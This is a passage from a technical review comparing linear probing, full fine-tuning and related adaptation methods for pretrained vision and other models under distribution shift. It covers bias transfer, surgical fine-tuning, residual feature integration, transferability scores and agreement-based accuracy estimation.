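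Full fine-tuning had the lowest error in all four settings, so keeping the weights completely unchanged did reduce accuracy somewhat. The size of the reduction is uncertain because each comparison used a single draw of training data. In the first setting it was 0.0025, less than full fine-tuning's spread of 0.0034 across three random initializations. The tests also used new shapes from the same family as the fine-tuning data. The study therefore covers a large domain distance and doesn't show which method would stay accurate under a further shift.

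### What zero-shot accuracy does measure

Zero-shot accuracy still helps predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) examines models fine-tuned on some domains and tested on others, and measures how closely each image's pretrained features match the text for its correct class. This alignment predicted success on the new domains better than the test images' similarity to the pretraining images did. Models still did poorly on weakly aligned images after fine-tuning. A low zero-shot score can therefore be a sign that a fine-tuned model will do poorly, though it doesn't identify which part of the model is at fault.

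For CLIP, high zero-shot accuracy is much more informative about the features than low accuracy. The caption-based head is linear, so zero-shot accuracy on a set of images is a lower bound on what the best linear head could achieve there with the frozen features. The same head is used for ID and OOD images, so if the bound is high on both, the features are good in roughly the sense that Kumar and colleagues require. If the bound is low, a better head may or may not exist, and we can only find out by searching for one.

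## Which shifts call for features that the pretrained model does not supply?

When even the best linear head on frozen features does poorly, the features may lack information the task needs, or the network may encode that information in a form that a linear head can't use. A pretrained model can also have a strong but misleading feature, such as a response to a background that usually accompanies one class. These problems need different remedies, and retraining the whole backbone doesn't solve all of them.

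### Absent, hidden and misleading features

The biological model scGPT was pretrained on the gene activity of cells separated from their tissue, so its features were learned without any information about where each cell had been. *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu, Nakada and colleagues, 2025) used these frozen features to predict which region of a human lymph node each cell came from. With 1,000 labelled cells, a linear head and a small nonlinear head both had F1 scores of 0.24 to 0.29. A network without pretraining that did receive the cells' positions scored about 0.47. Full fine-tuning could not have supplied the positions either, because scGPT has no input for them.

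Retraining can add a missing feature only if the inputs contain the information and the labelled examples show that it matters. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) fully fine-tuned networks to recognize 15 kinds of object in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse set of photographs. They used 128 training images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, whose photographs come largely from richer regions. The right object was among the top five guesses 8.4% of the time for a network pretrained on ImageNet and 13.1% for one pretrained on a more diverse dataset. When 20% of the training images came from Dollar Street, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%, so adding a few Dollar Street images helped more than diversifying the pretraining data.

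In other cases the information is present, but a linear head cannot recover it. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, created such a case by adding noise to the weights of a CIFAR-10 network with three blocks of layers. With noise in the second block, retraining only the head gave 34.8% accuracy, while retraining only the third block gave 59.7%. The third block's only input is the output of the noisy second block, so that output still contained information that the head could not recover from the final features. Retraining the second block gave 92.6%. The airflow model was a similar case.

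Models of electrical brain signals show how often pretrained features may fall short. *Brain4FMs* (2026) compares frozen encoders with fully fine-tuned ones across many models and datasets. Full fine-tuning brought moderate gains in most cases and large gains in a few. Where the gains were large, the paper concludes that the frozen features were a useful starting point but needed reshaping. Frozen encoders sometimes did better, but generally where transfer was weak or unstable, so those wins are not a sign of strong features. Combinations of model and dataset ranked similarly under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

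A linear head can easily use a misleading feature. Networks pretrained on ImageNet associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chain-link fence". In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, which has no fence class, and laid the pattern over the test images. The network's predictions shifted heavily toward particular classes, but the predictions of a network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. Freezing the backbone keeps this kind of response in the features, although a new head may give it less weight.

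### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Pretraining can help with a shift only if it provides information about the new data that the task's training data lack. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, call a shift in-support if every shifted input could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and out-of-support if some could not. If 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, reversing these proportions is an in-support shift, because the training data contain every combination of animal and setting. Moving from daytime to night-time photographs is an out-of-support shift.

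They prove why the distinction matters for a one-layer classifier with weights w. The training inputs lie in a subspace S, as in the linear model of Kumar and colleagues. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from weights w₀, ends at

ŵ = w_S + Pw₀

provided that the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable. The term w_S lies in S and depends only on the training data. The term Pw₀ is the part of the initial weights orthogonal to S. The gradient argument from the model of Kumar and colleagues applies here too, so training never changes the weights outside S. Inside S the loss has a single minimum.

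For an input in S, the second term is zero, so pretrained and random initial weights lead to the same prediction, however good the pretraining was. For an input with components outside S, the prediction also depends on the initial weights. Full fine-tuning leaves the part of the pretrained weights outside S unchanged. In the two-layer model of Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, changes to the head also alter predictions outside S.

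Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four artificial shifts of ImageNet:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes are rare and 500 common | The frequencies are reversed | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
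| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy expected from its ID accuracy, based on the trend among models trained from scratch. Pretrained vision transformers had substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint and the flip, but almost none on the spurious tint and the label shift. Some of these models were fine-tuned with LP-FT, so starting from a fitted head did not change the pattern.

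In a comparison of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch, some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.80% on ImageNetV2. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, so scale did not remove this limit.

Natural datasets mix both types of shift, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones and used it to divide each shifted dataset in two. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more with the images that looked unlike ImageNet than with the rest. On ImageNetV2, it helped little with either part. They suggest that ImageNetV2 is harder than ImageNet but contains little that requires extrapolation.

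The study compares pretraining with training from scratch, not freezing with full fine-tuning. But if pretraining helps with an in-support shift only by raising ID accuracy, then the adaptation method with the higher ID accuracy should usually do better after the shift too. This tends to favour full fine-tuning, which did beat linear probing on ImageNetV2 in both studies from the early 2020s.

This inference isn't certain, because light fine-tuning can also keep a model from learning a bias in the fine-tuning data. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a very low learning rate or for few epochs, it kept substantial effective robustness even on the spurious tint shift. Presumably CLIP had never learned to connect those tints with classes, and light training did little to teach it. But although the models trained this way were robust for their ID accuracy, they were generally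 less accurate on both the original and the shifted images.

### Correcting the training data

Correcting for a bias in the labelled data requires better data or a change to the training, whichever layers the developer retrains. On FMoW, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined a pretrained CLIP ResNet-50 with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on data that give every region equal weight. Pretraining and reweighting each improved effective robustness in the worst region, and the combination improved it most. The two methods also corrected errors on mostly different images. Reweighting does not change the features, so the fine-tuned network must already have had features useful for the neglected regions, but its original last layer did not use them well. However, the reweighting used labelled images from the OOD validation set.

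Their experiment with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, shows that a pretrained model may need only a few corrected examples. The task was to tell blond hair from other hair. In CelebA, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. They built a small training set from photographs of women, digitally changing the hair colour so that each woman appeared once as blond and once as not blond. Gender, age and hairstyle therefore did not predict the label.

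CLIP fine-tuned on just 64 of these edited images was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, as measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but they needed many more examples to approach the same overall accuracy. The edited images removed the shortcut but included no men, so the model relied on pretraining to extend what it learned from women to men.

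This result doesn't show that 64 examples can teach a backbone new features. The model started from CLIP's caption-based head for "blond" and "non-blond", and CLIP probably already had good features for hair colour. A linear probe on the same 64 images might have done as well, but the study did not include one.

### Do biases survive fine-tuning?

The theorem about initial weights also explains how full fine-tuning can preserve a harmful feature. If the pretrained model responds to something that never varies in the new training data, fine-tuning produces no gradient that would remove the response. Salman and colleagues use essentially the same argument for a linear model with fewer examples than input dimensions, then test it on real networks.

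One study planted a bias by adding a small yellow square to some dog photographs in ImageNet before pretraining a ResNet-18 on the dataset. It then adapted the network to other datasets and measured how often adding the square turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. It also tested biases in ordinary photographs, including one where dogs appeared with people during pretraining but cats did not. The table summarizes what bias remained after adaptation.

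| Bias from pretraining | Data for the new task | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Remains | Remains, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares added equally to all classes | Partly remains | Disappears |
| People appear with dogs but not cats | Cats and dogs without people | Remains | Remains |
| Older men and younger women are more common | Equal numbers by age and gender | Remains | Remains |
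| Chain-like pattern and yellow circle in ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Remains | Remains |

Full fine-tuning clearly does better in the second row, where the new data contradict the bias. In a further test on CIFAR-10, other architectures were more resistant to the square than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning, but not with a frozen backbone. Planting the square in more of the pretraining images made the original network more sensitive to it but did not have this effect on the adapted networks, so even a rare pattern in pretraining can affect a network after adaptation.

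The age and gender result shows that full fine-tuning alone is not always enough. Although the new training set had 2,500 faces in each of the four groups, the fully fine-tuned network remained more sensitive to gender than one whose pretraining data had been balanced. A yellow square is unrelated to the content of a photograph, so a network can stop responding to it without losing much useful information. Age and gender affect many of the same parts of a face, which probably makes them harder to separate.

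Wang and Russakovsky reached a more optimistic conclusion, although they found that biases can carry over. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to classify gender in CelebA and three others on less gendered attributes. They fully fine-tuned each on 1,024 images for 11 new tasks and compared how much more often the model made false positives for one gender than the other. Pretraining on gender increased this gap for four tasks (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) but not for the other seven.

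The bias carried over more when gender correlated strongly with the new label, when gender was easier to detect than the label, and when there were few training images. The effect of gendered pretraining disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data removed much of the bias. In one experiment, women appeared in only 20% of the training images labelled as having bags under the eyes. Wang and Russakovsky raised that share for a network pretrained with MoCo, keeping the test data and the number of training images the same. The table shows the results.

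| Share of women among positive training images | AUROC | Gap in false positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Reweighting existing images instead of collecting new ones also helped, but less. At the equivalent of 40%, the gap was −0.17 and the AUROC was 0.86.

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between the two studies' results to the frozen layers in Salman and colleagues' experiments. That explains the yellow square result, since full fine-tuning removed the model's reliance on the square once the data contradicted it, but not the age experiment, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. Salman and colleagues also tested for any remaining sensitivity, while Wang and Russakovsky tested for a large reduction in unequal errors. Both findings can be right if retraining on corrected data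 removes much of a bias but not all of it.

Later work suggests that larger pretrained models retain their biases more strongly. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that BiT, which was pretrained on a large dataset, started with strong gender associations and kept them after fine-tuning, while a small ResNet-18 mostly took on the associations of the new data. The features of BiT and CLIP also changed less than those of the other models.

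*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) offers a possible theoretical reason. It finds that in networks like those of Anguita and colleagues, there is no implicit penalty for using a dimension inherited from pretraining if its weight keeps the same sign, while a new dimension carries the usual penalty. Fine-tuning therefore needs less data when the inherited features are right. But wrongly inherited features also escape the penalty, so removing them takes a separate step. Anguita and colleagues avoided this preference for old signs in their own model by resetting its output to zero before fine-tuning.

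Chest X-rays provide a less certain example. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found that one component of an ImageNet transformer focused on text in the corner of the image, such as a hospital label, in 123 of 200 X-rays. After full fine-tuning, it still did so in 121 of those 123. They argue that the text remained useful for predicting the training labels, so training did not discourage the response. However, they also used a low learning rate, which was lower still for layers nearer the input, so the fine-tuning may have been too gentle to change this component much.

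Attention to the text doesn't prove that the text affects the diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the component attending to the text in a fine-tuned X-ray classifier, 5% of the predictions changed, and images with the problem were no more likely to be affected than others. Switching off two further components changed 10%, again with no difference between the groups. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the results fit equally well with a classifier that barely uses the text.

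A developer may not need to retrain the backbone to reduce the influence of a misleading feature. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images from different classes that a frozen encoder places very close together. These pairs almost always share a misleading attribute, so they can reveal it without bias labels. A single linear map learned from the pairs gave competitive results on every dataset tested. When images had two biases at once, several recent methods that need a description of the bias in words did worse than an ordinary classifier on the frozen features.

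Training a backbone to rely less on a spurious feature can also help a later task. In *BiasFlow* (2026), a backbone first learned to recognize blond hair from data in which hair colour correlated with gender. It was then frozen, and a new head was trained to recognize smiling. When the backbone's training had reduced its reliance on gender, worst-group accuracy on the smiling task was 79.6% instead of 74.0%, and overall accuracy was 82.4% instead of 80.4%. *BiasFlow* doesn't claim that the weaker gender feature caused the gain.

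Retraining the whole model can be worse than retraining only the last layer, even when the aim is to remove a bias. In *SWiFT* (2025), full fine-tuning on reweighted data gave inconsistent results, and retraining the last layer generally produced less bias and better AUROC than three versions of full fine-tuning. But retraining only the last layer sometimes gave poor AUROC. This method works only if the backbone has captured the features the task needs and keeps them separate from the misleading ones. Freezing the backbone is therefore most harmful when it entangles needed features with misleading ones and the new data contain enough counterexamples for a retrained backbone to separate them.

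### Retraining only the layers that the shift affects

If a shift makes only some layers unsuitable, a developer could retrain those and keep the rest, which Lee and colleagues call surgical fine-tuning. They trained a network on a large source dataset, retrained one block of layers on a small labelled set from the shifted distribution, and tested the network on new data from that distribution. The method requires labels from the shifted distribution, which a developer preparing for an unknown shift doesn't have. The results show which features stop working under a given shift, but not which method generalizes best without training data from it.

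They distinguish three kinds of shift. An input shift changes how the images look, for example by blurring them. A feature shift brings in new subtypes of the same classes. An output shift changes how the features relate to the labels. The table gives percent accuracy on the shifted data; for Waterbirds and CelebA, this is the accuracy on the worst group.

| Kind of shift | Dataset | No adaptation | All layers retrained | Best single block | Where that block lies |
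|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First block |
| Input | ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First block |
| Feature | Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Feature | Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| Output | CIFAR-Flip (relabelled classes) | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Output | Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
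| Output | CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

The gains over retraining everything are often small, and on Living-17 the gain is within the variation between runs. The location of the best block is more informative than the size of the gain. On corrupted images, the old head and later layers still work once the first layers have learned to compensate for the corruption. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the features are good enough, and a head trained on balanced data can give less weight to the misleading background or gender.

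A CLIP model showed a similar pattern on two of the *WILDS* tasks. On Camelyon17, where the shift between hospitals mostly affects appearance, retraining only the first embedding layer reached 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for all layers and 90.1% for the last layer. On FMoW, retraining the last three blocks reached 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers and 36.9% for the last layer. On both tasks, retraining only the last layer, which keeps the whole backbone frozen, did worst, and retraining the right part of the backbone did best. These gaps shrank when Lee and colleagues used AdamW, so the choice of optimizer accounts for some of the difference.

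Two small theorems explain why the best layers to tune differ between shifts. Suppose the shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, as some changes of brightness and some kinds of blur do. Replacing the first-layer weights B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly. If the first layer is frozen instead, its features may miss directions that now matter, and then no head can give the right answers.

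Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every label is multiplied by t. Multiplying the head by t solves the problem, while retraining only the first layer may not. For example, if t = −1, the correct outputs may all be negative. ReLU units never have negative values, so a network that uses them cannot produce negative outputs if the head's weights are positive.

A further theorem, by Lee and colleagues, shows that retraining only the first layer of a two-layer linear network can beat retraining both layers. In some settings where the shifted data have a few new input directions and few labelled examples, first-layer tuning reaches zero error with high probability, while full fine-tuning has a positive error throughout training. Full fine-tuning also changes the head, which then no longer fits features along directions that the small training set doesn't cover. The same mismatch appears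 in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, but the remedy here is the opposite of linear probing, because it keeps the head and retrains the features.

The proof shows only that such cases exist. In experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage of retraining one block over retraining everything shrank as labelled target data increased.

Retraining fewer layers mattered much more when there were no labels. Lee and colleagues continuously adapted a network to unlabelled test images by training it to make more confident and consistent predictions. On ImageNet-C, updating all layers reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

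### Adding new features beside the old ones

A developer can also keep all the pretrained features and train a second network to supply what they lack. Xu and colleagues call their version residual feature integration, or REFINE. A frozen backbone computes the pretrained features, a smaller trainable encoder computes new ones, and a head combines both. In the lymph-node task, the encoder received the cell positions that scGPT lacks. With 1,000 labelled cells, REFINE raised the F1 score to about 0.52, higher than the scores from the frozen features and from the network trained from scratch. With 3,000 cells, its score exceeded 0.70.

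They prove a guarantee for regression with squared error. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most

ρ^(2d/(2β+d)) · n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n

where n is the number of labelled examples, d the number of input dimensions, p the number of frozen features, and β the smoothness of the true function. The quantity ρ measures what remains of the true function after the best linear head on the frozen features has explained as much as it can.

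If the frozen features are excellent, ρ is close to zero and the bound approaches p/n, the error from learning a linear head. If they are useless, the first term shrinks at the same rate as the error of a network trained from scratch. With nine input dimensions and β = 1.5, for example, the first term shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it requires 16 times as many examples, while halving p/n requires only twice as many. In this case, reducing ρ by a factor of ten makes the first term about 32 times smaller. Good frozen features can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed, even if they are incomplete.

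To get the full benefit, a developer would have to match the new encoder's size to ρ, which is unknown in practice. With an encoder of fixed size, the theorem still guarantees that the error shrinks at least as fast as it does when training from scratch, up to logarithmic factors. Linear probing lacks this guarantee because part of its error is irreducible.

The table gives accuracy in percent on several transfers between datasets. In the last two, a transformer classifies product reviews as positive or negative.

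| Pretraining → new task | From scratch | Linear probing | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 56.6 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 48.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.4 |
| Clip art → sketches | 18.9 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 20.3 |
| USPS → MNIST (handwritten digits) | 62.1 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 70.0 |
| Book reviews → kitchen reviews | 71.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
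| DVD reviews → electronics reviews | 68.5 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 70.3 |

REFINE beat linear probing and LoRA on all seven. On the first, it scored 2.2 points below training from scratch. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a guarantee about rates allows some loss at any particular amount of data.

Xu and colleagues also deliberately damaged the pretraining by assigning random labels to some of the CIFAR-10 images. With 40% of the labels changed, the frozen features were still good. Linear probing reached 65.5%, compared with 56.1% for training from scratch, and REFINE's added encoder raised accuracy only slightly, to 66.2%. With 80% changed, linear probing fell to 19.5%, while REFINE relied almost entirely on the added encoder and reached 56.6%, about the same as training from scratch.

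These comparisons leave out full fine-tuning, so they don't show whether adding features is better than retraining the old ones. The networks are also small and their accuracies low by current standards. Most importantly, in both the theorem and the experiments, the test data come from the same distribution as the labeled training data. The new encoder learns only from those labels, so it can pick up a shortcut that fails after a further shift. Hiding random input channels during training, as MaskGen does, is one way to reduce this risk.

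Kumar and colleagues tested a similar method, side-tuning, under such a shift. On Living-17, where the pretrained features were already good, side-tuning kept about three quarters of linear probing's OOD advantage over full fine-tuning.

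## Can one tell in advance which method will do better?

A developer choosing between linear probing and full fine-tuning always has labelled in-distribution (ID) data. Some also have unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will run, and a few can get some of those labelled. Researchers have proposed many signals that might help, but they have mostly tested them on related questions, such as which backbone to download or which learning rate to use. None of the researchers cited below tested whether a signal predicts which of the two methods will do better out of distribution (OOD) for a given backbone.

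### The gap in ID accuracy

The easiest signal to obtain is the ID gap, the accuracy of full fine-tuning minus that of linear probing on held-out ID data. If a large gap comes from features that the pretrained model lacks, full fine-tuning might also have the advantage after a shift. The comparison in the table is this reference's own, calculated from the scores that Kumar and colleagues published for their ten test sets. Positive numbers mean that full fine-tuning did better.

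| Training set | ID gap | OOD gap |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | +7.4 | −4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | +5.5 | +9.6 on CIFAR-10.1, −2.7 on STL |
| Entity-30 | +3.0 | −2.5 |
| ImageNet | +2.0 | +1.8 on ImageNetV2, −5.9 on Sketch, −17.9 on A, −18.2 on R |
| Living-17 | +0.6 | −4.4 |
| DomainNet | −4.9 | −24.2 |

Picking the method that did better ID would have given the better OOD method on only three of the ten test sets: CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and DomainNet. The ID gap between the methods was largest on FMoW, where fine-tuning did better ID but linear probing did better OOD.

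A better threshold would not help much. A training set has the same ID gap regardless of which OOD data the model is tested on, and with CIFAR-10's gap of 5.5 points, full fine-tuning clearly won on one OOD test set and lost on another. Any rule based on the gap alone can therefore be right in at most eight of the ten cases, and always choosing linear probing is also right in eight.

The correlation between the ID and OOD gaps is 0.66, but much of that comes from DomainNet, where full fine-tuning did badly on both ID and OOD data. Without DomainNet, the correlation is 0.40. A negative ID gap, where full fine-tuning trails a linear head, may still be a useful warning. Full fine-tuning can normally fit the task at least as well as a linear head, so a negative gap probably means that its settings are poor or the training set is too small.

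The ID gap looks more informative when the task stays the same and the backbone changes. On Living-17, the gap was 0.6 points with MoCo-v2, and linear probing did better OOD. With the weaker MoCo-v1, the gap was 4 points, and full fine-tuning did better. In flood mapping, the DeCUR backbone also had both the largest ID gap and the largest OOD lead for full fine-tuning. These are only two tasks, though, and neither shows how large the gap must be before the better method changes.

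ID accuracy is a better guide when every candidate is fully fine-tuned. Naganuma and colleagues found that among their 100 backbones, ID and OOD accuracy were highly correlated once ID accuracy was high enough, so choosing by ID validation gave near-optimal models. But they did not include frozen backbones, which may not follow the same trend. A backbone's reported ImageNet accuracy was a less reliable guide. One set of newer training recipes raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by more than 5%, but the resulting networks often did worse OOD after fine-tuning than the original ones.

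### Scores computed from frozen features

A transferability score estimates how well a backbone will do on a new task before anyone trains it on that task. The developer runs labelled examples through the frozen backbone and computes one number from the outputs. LEEP, LogME and the H-score are well-known scores of this kind.

LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) needs a backbone that still has its original classifier. It measures how well the old classes predict the new labels:

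LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) θ(xᵢ)_z

Here θ(xᵢ)_z is the probability that the old classifier assigns to old class z for example i, and P(yᵢ | z) is the estimated probability of the new label given that old class. If the old classifier predicts "dock" for nearly every harbour image and few others, the harbour images will raise the score.

LogME uses the features themselves, collected in a matrix F. *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) gives it as

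LogME = (1/(C·n)) Σ_c log p(y_c | F)

where C is the number of classes and y_c marks the examples that belong to class c. The probability p(y_c | F) is an average over all possible linear heads, so a head that happens to fit a small sample well cannot inflate the score by itself.

The H-score is high when the class averages lie far apart in feature space and the features are not redundant. It equals the trace of Σ_F⁻¹Σ_B, where Σ_F is the covariance of the features and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the ratio of a backbone's H-score to that of the best possible features for the task. The ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a low value would be a direct sign that better features exist, but computing it requires those best features, which nobody has before training.

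A developer who computes these scores on ID examples learns nothing about the later shift. The scores also give one number per backbone, while the developer must choose between two methods for the same backbone. A low score might be a reason to retrain the features, but none of these studies establishes how low it would have to be.

The scores often rank backbones poorly on medical images, even though they were designed for this. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven scores on eight datasets. For each dataset, they fully fine-tuned ResNet-18s pretrained on different data and compared the resulting ranking with the one each score predicted. Agreement between the rankings was low on all eight datasets.

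The scores were even less reliable on small samples. When Claßen and colleagues drew different 5% samples from a breast ultrasound dataset, LogME ranked a backbone pretrained on blood cells first for some samples and last for others. After fine-tuning, the same backbone finished third, sixth or tenth, depending on the sample. Some of the variation that the scores fail to predict is therefore due to chance.

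In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 23 models for three-dimensional scans on 14 tasks. They used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings predicted by LogME and the H-score with the models' rankings after fine-tuning. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On four segmentation tasks, both scores had a τ of about −0.1. On five classification and regression tasks, LogME had a τ of 0.05 and the H-score had a τ of −0.02.

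Tang and colleagues' own score, InsightRank, did better, with a τ of 0.43 on nine segmentation tasks and 0.35 on the other five tasks. Its three top-ranked models included the best one on four of the nine segmentation tasks but on none of the other five, even though the team had used those five to develop it.

Results on surgical video were much better for one score, LogME. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a τ of about 0.83 for LogME on two datasets, but a slightly negative τ for another score, TransRate. A developer would have to know beforehand which score suits the task.

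Linear-probing accuracy also measures frozen features, and it can rank backbones differently from accuracy after full fine-tuning. On Living-17, the OOD accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 was about 13 points higher than MoCo-v1's with linear probing but about 4 points lower with full fine-tuning. A developer who chooses a backbone by its linear-probing accuracy and then fully fine-tunes it may therefore choose the wrong one.

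High zero-shot accuracy isn't enough to tell which method will do better. High probe accuracy isn't necessarily a reason to prefer linear probing either, because it may predict success for both methods. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), 11 language models learned new relations built on ones they already knew. The new relations generalized better after fine-tuning when a linear probe could already read the old ones from the pretrained model.

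Another option is to start training and extrapolate. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts the final performance of a fine-tuning run from a description of the dataset and a short trial run. Extending the trial beyond 100 steps improves the prediction only slightly. The experiments include more than 1,300 runs, but they use LoRA and do not test full fine-tuning.

### How far away are the new data?

Theory suggests that a large domain distance makes it more likely that the pretrained features need retraining, while a large ID-OOD shift makes retraining riskier. A single measure of "distance" could therefore mislead, and when both distances are large, there are reasons both for and against retraining.

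The simplest measure of domain distance, whether pretraining covered the same kind of data, was a poor guide to performance in Tang and colleagues' benchmark. A model pretrained only on T1-weighted MRI scans did worse at estimating age from T1-weighted brain scans than one pretrained on a mixture of scan types. Models pretrained on head and neck scans produced the best results even on heart and kidney tasks. A network without any pretraining came second at estimating age, ahead of all seven networks of the same design pretrained on the full head-and-neck collection. These models were all fine-tuned, so the results concern the value of pretraining, not of freezing.

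Some transferability scores are meant to measure the distance directly. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) describes one, ETran, that estimates whether the new dataset is in or out of distribution for the pretrained model. Like the other scores, it is used to choose among backbones.

A developer with unlabelled OOD inputs can gauge the ID-OOD shift by training a classifier to tell them from ID inputs. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the shift in the inputs is probably small, and the method that does better ID will usually do better OOD too. If it separates them easily, the shift may be large, or the two sets may differ in some trivial way, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of each scan. The classifier uses no task labels, so it can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answers.

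Cohen-Wang and colleagues used such a classifier, but they used it to compare pretraining with training from scratch. A related quantity, the H-divergence, appears in theoretical upper limits on OOD error. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) notes that these limits tend to be loose for deep networks, meaning they allow much larger errors than the networks actually make.

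Distance in feature space is another possible measure. In the flood and land-cover tests, freezing did relatively better where that distance was larger, but the tasks differed too.

### Which layers have large gradients?

Gradients might show which parts of a backbone to retrain. For each layer, Lee and colleagues divide the size of the gradient by the size of the weights and give layers with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. This takes only one training run. When they added noise to one block of layers, that block consistently got a higher learning rate than the others. With the noise in the last layer, the method reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for full fine-tuning.

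Those gradients came from labelled examples of the shifted data. With only ID labels, the ratio shows which layers would change most to fit the ID task, and these may be unrelated to the later shift. A large gradient can even be a reason to freeze a layer, as with the first layer of vision transformers fine-tuned with SGD.

### Agreement between models on unlabelled data

The most relevant signal that needs no OOD labels is how often several models agree. Where the ID and OOD accuracies of different models lie close to a line, as they do on FMoW, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer tend to lie close to the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can find the line from unlabelled OOD inputs and use it to estimate accuracy:

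Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that a straight line fits better. The developer trains at least three models, measures how often each pair agrees on ID and on OOD inputs, and fits a and b to those rates. The developer then uses the equation to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is −0.6, a model with 90% ID accuracy has an estimated OOD accuracy of 71%.

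Linear probing can have higher OOD accuracy despite lower ID accuracy only if its line is higher, so a developer could fit a separate line for each method and compare the estimated OOD accuracies. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that the agreement and accuracy lines match for both linear probes and fully fine-tuned models, which makes this approach plausible. However, the paper estimates the accuracy of individual models and doesn't use the estimates to choose a method.

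The approach works only if the models differ enough, and only starting each one from a different random head reliably achieved this. Models trained on the same data in different orders, or on different subsets of it, agreed too often OOD, which makes their estimated accuracy too high. For linear probes on CLIP tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error of the estimate was 15% of the true accuracy with random heads and 37% with reordered data.

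The effect was weaker under full fine-tuning, so comparing models that differ only in data order would probably overrate linear probing. Starting from random heads also doesn't help if the developer fits the probe by penalized logistic regression until it converges, as Kumar and colleagues did, because every start leads to the same solution. To get different solutions, the developer would have to stop before convergence.

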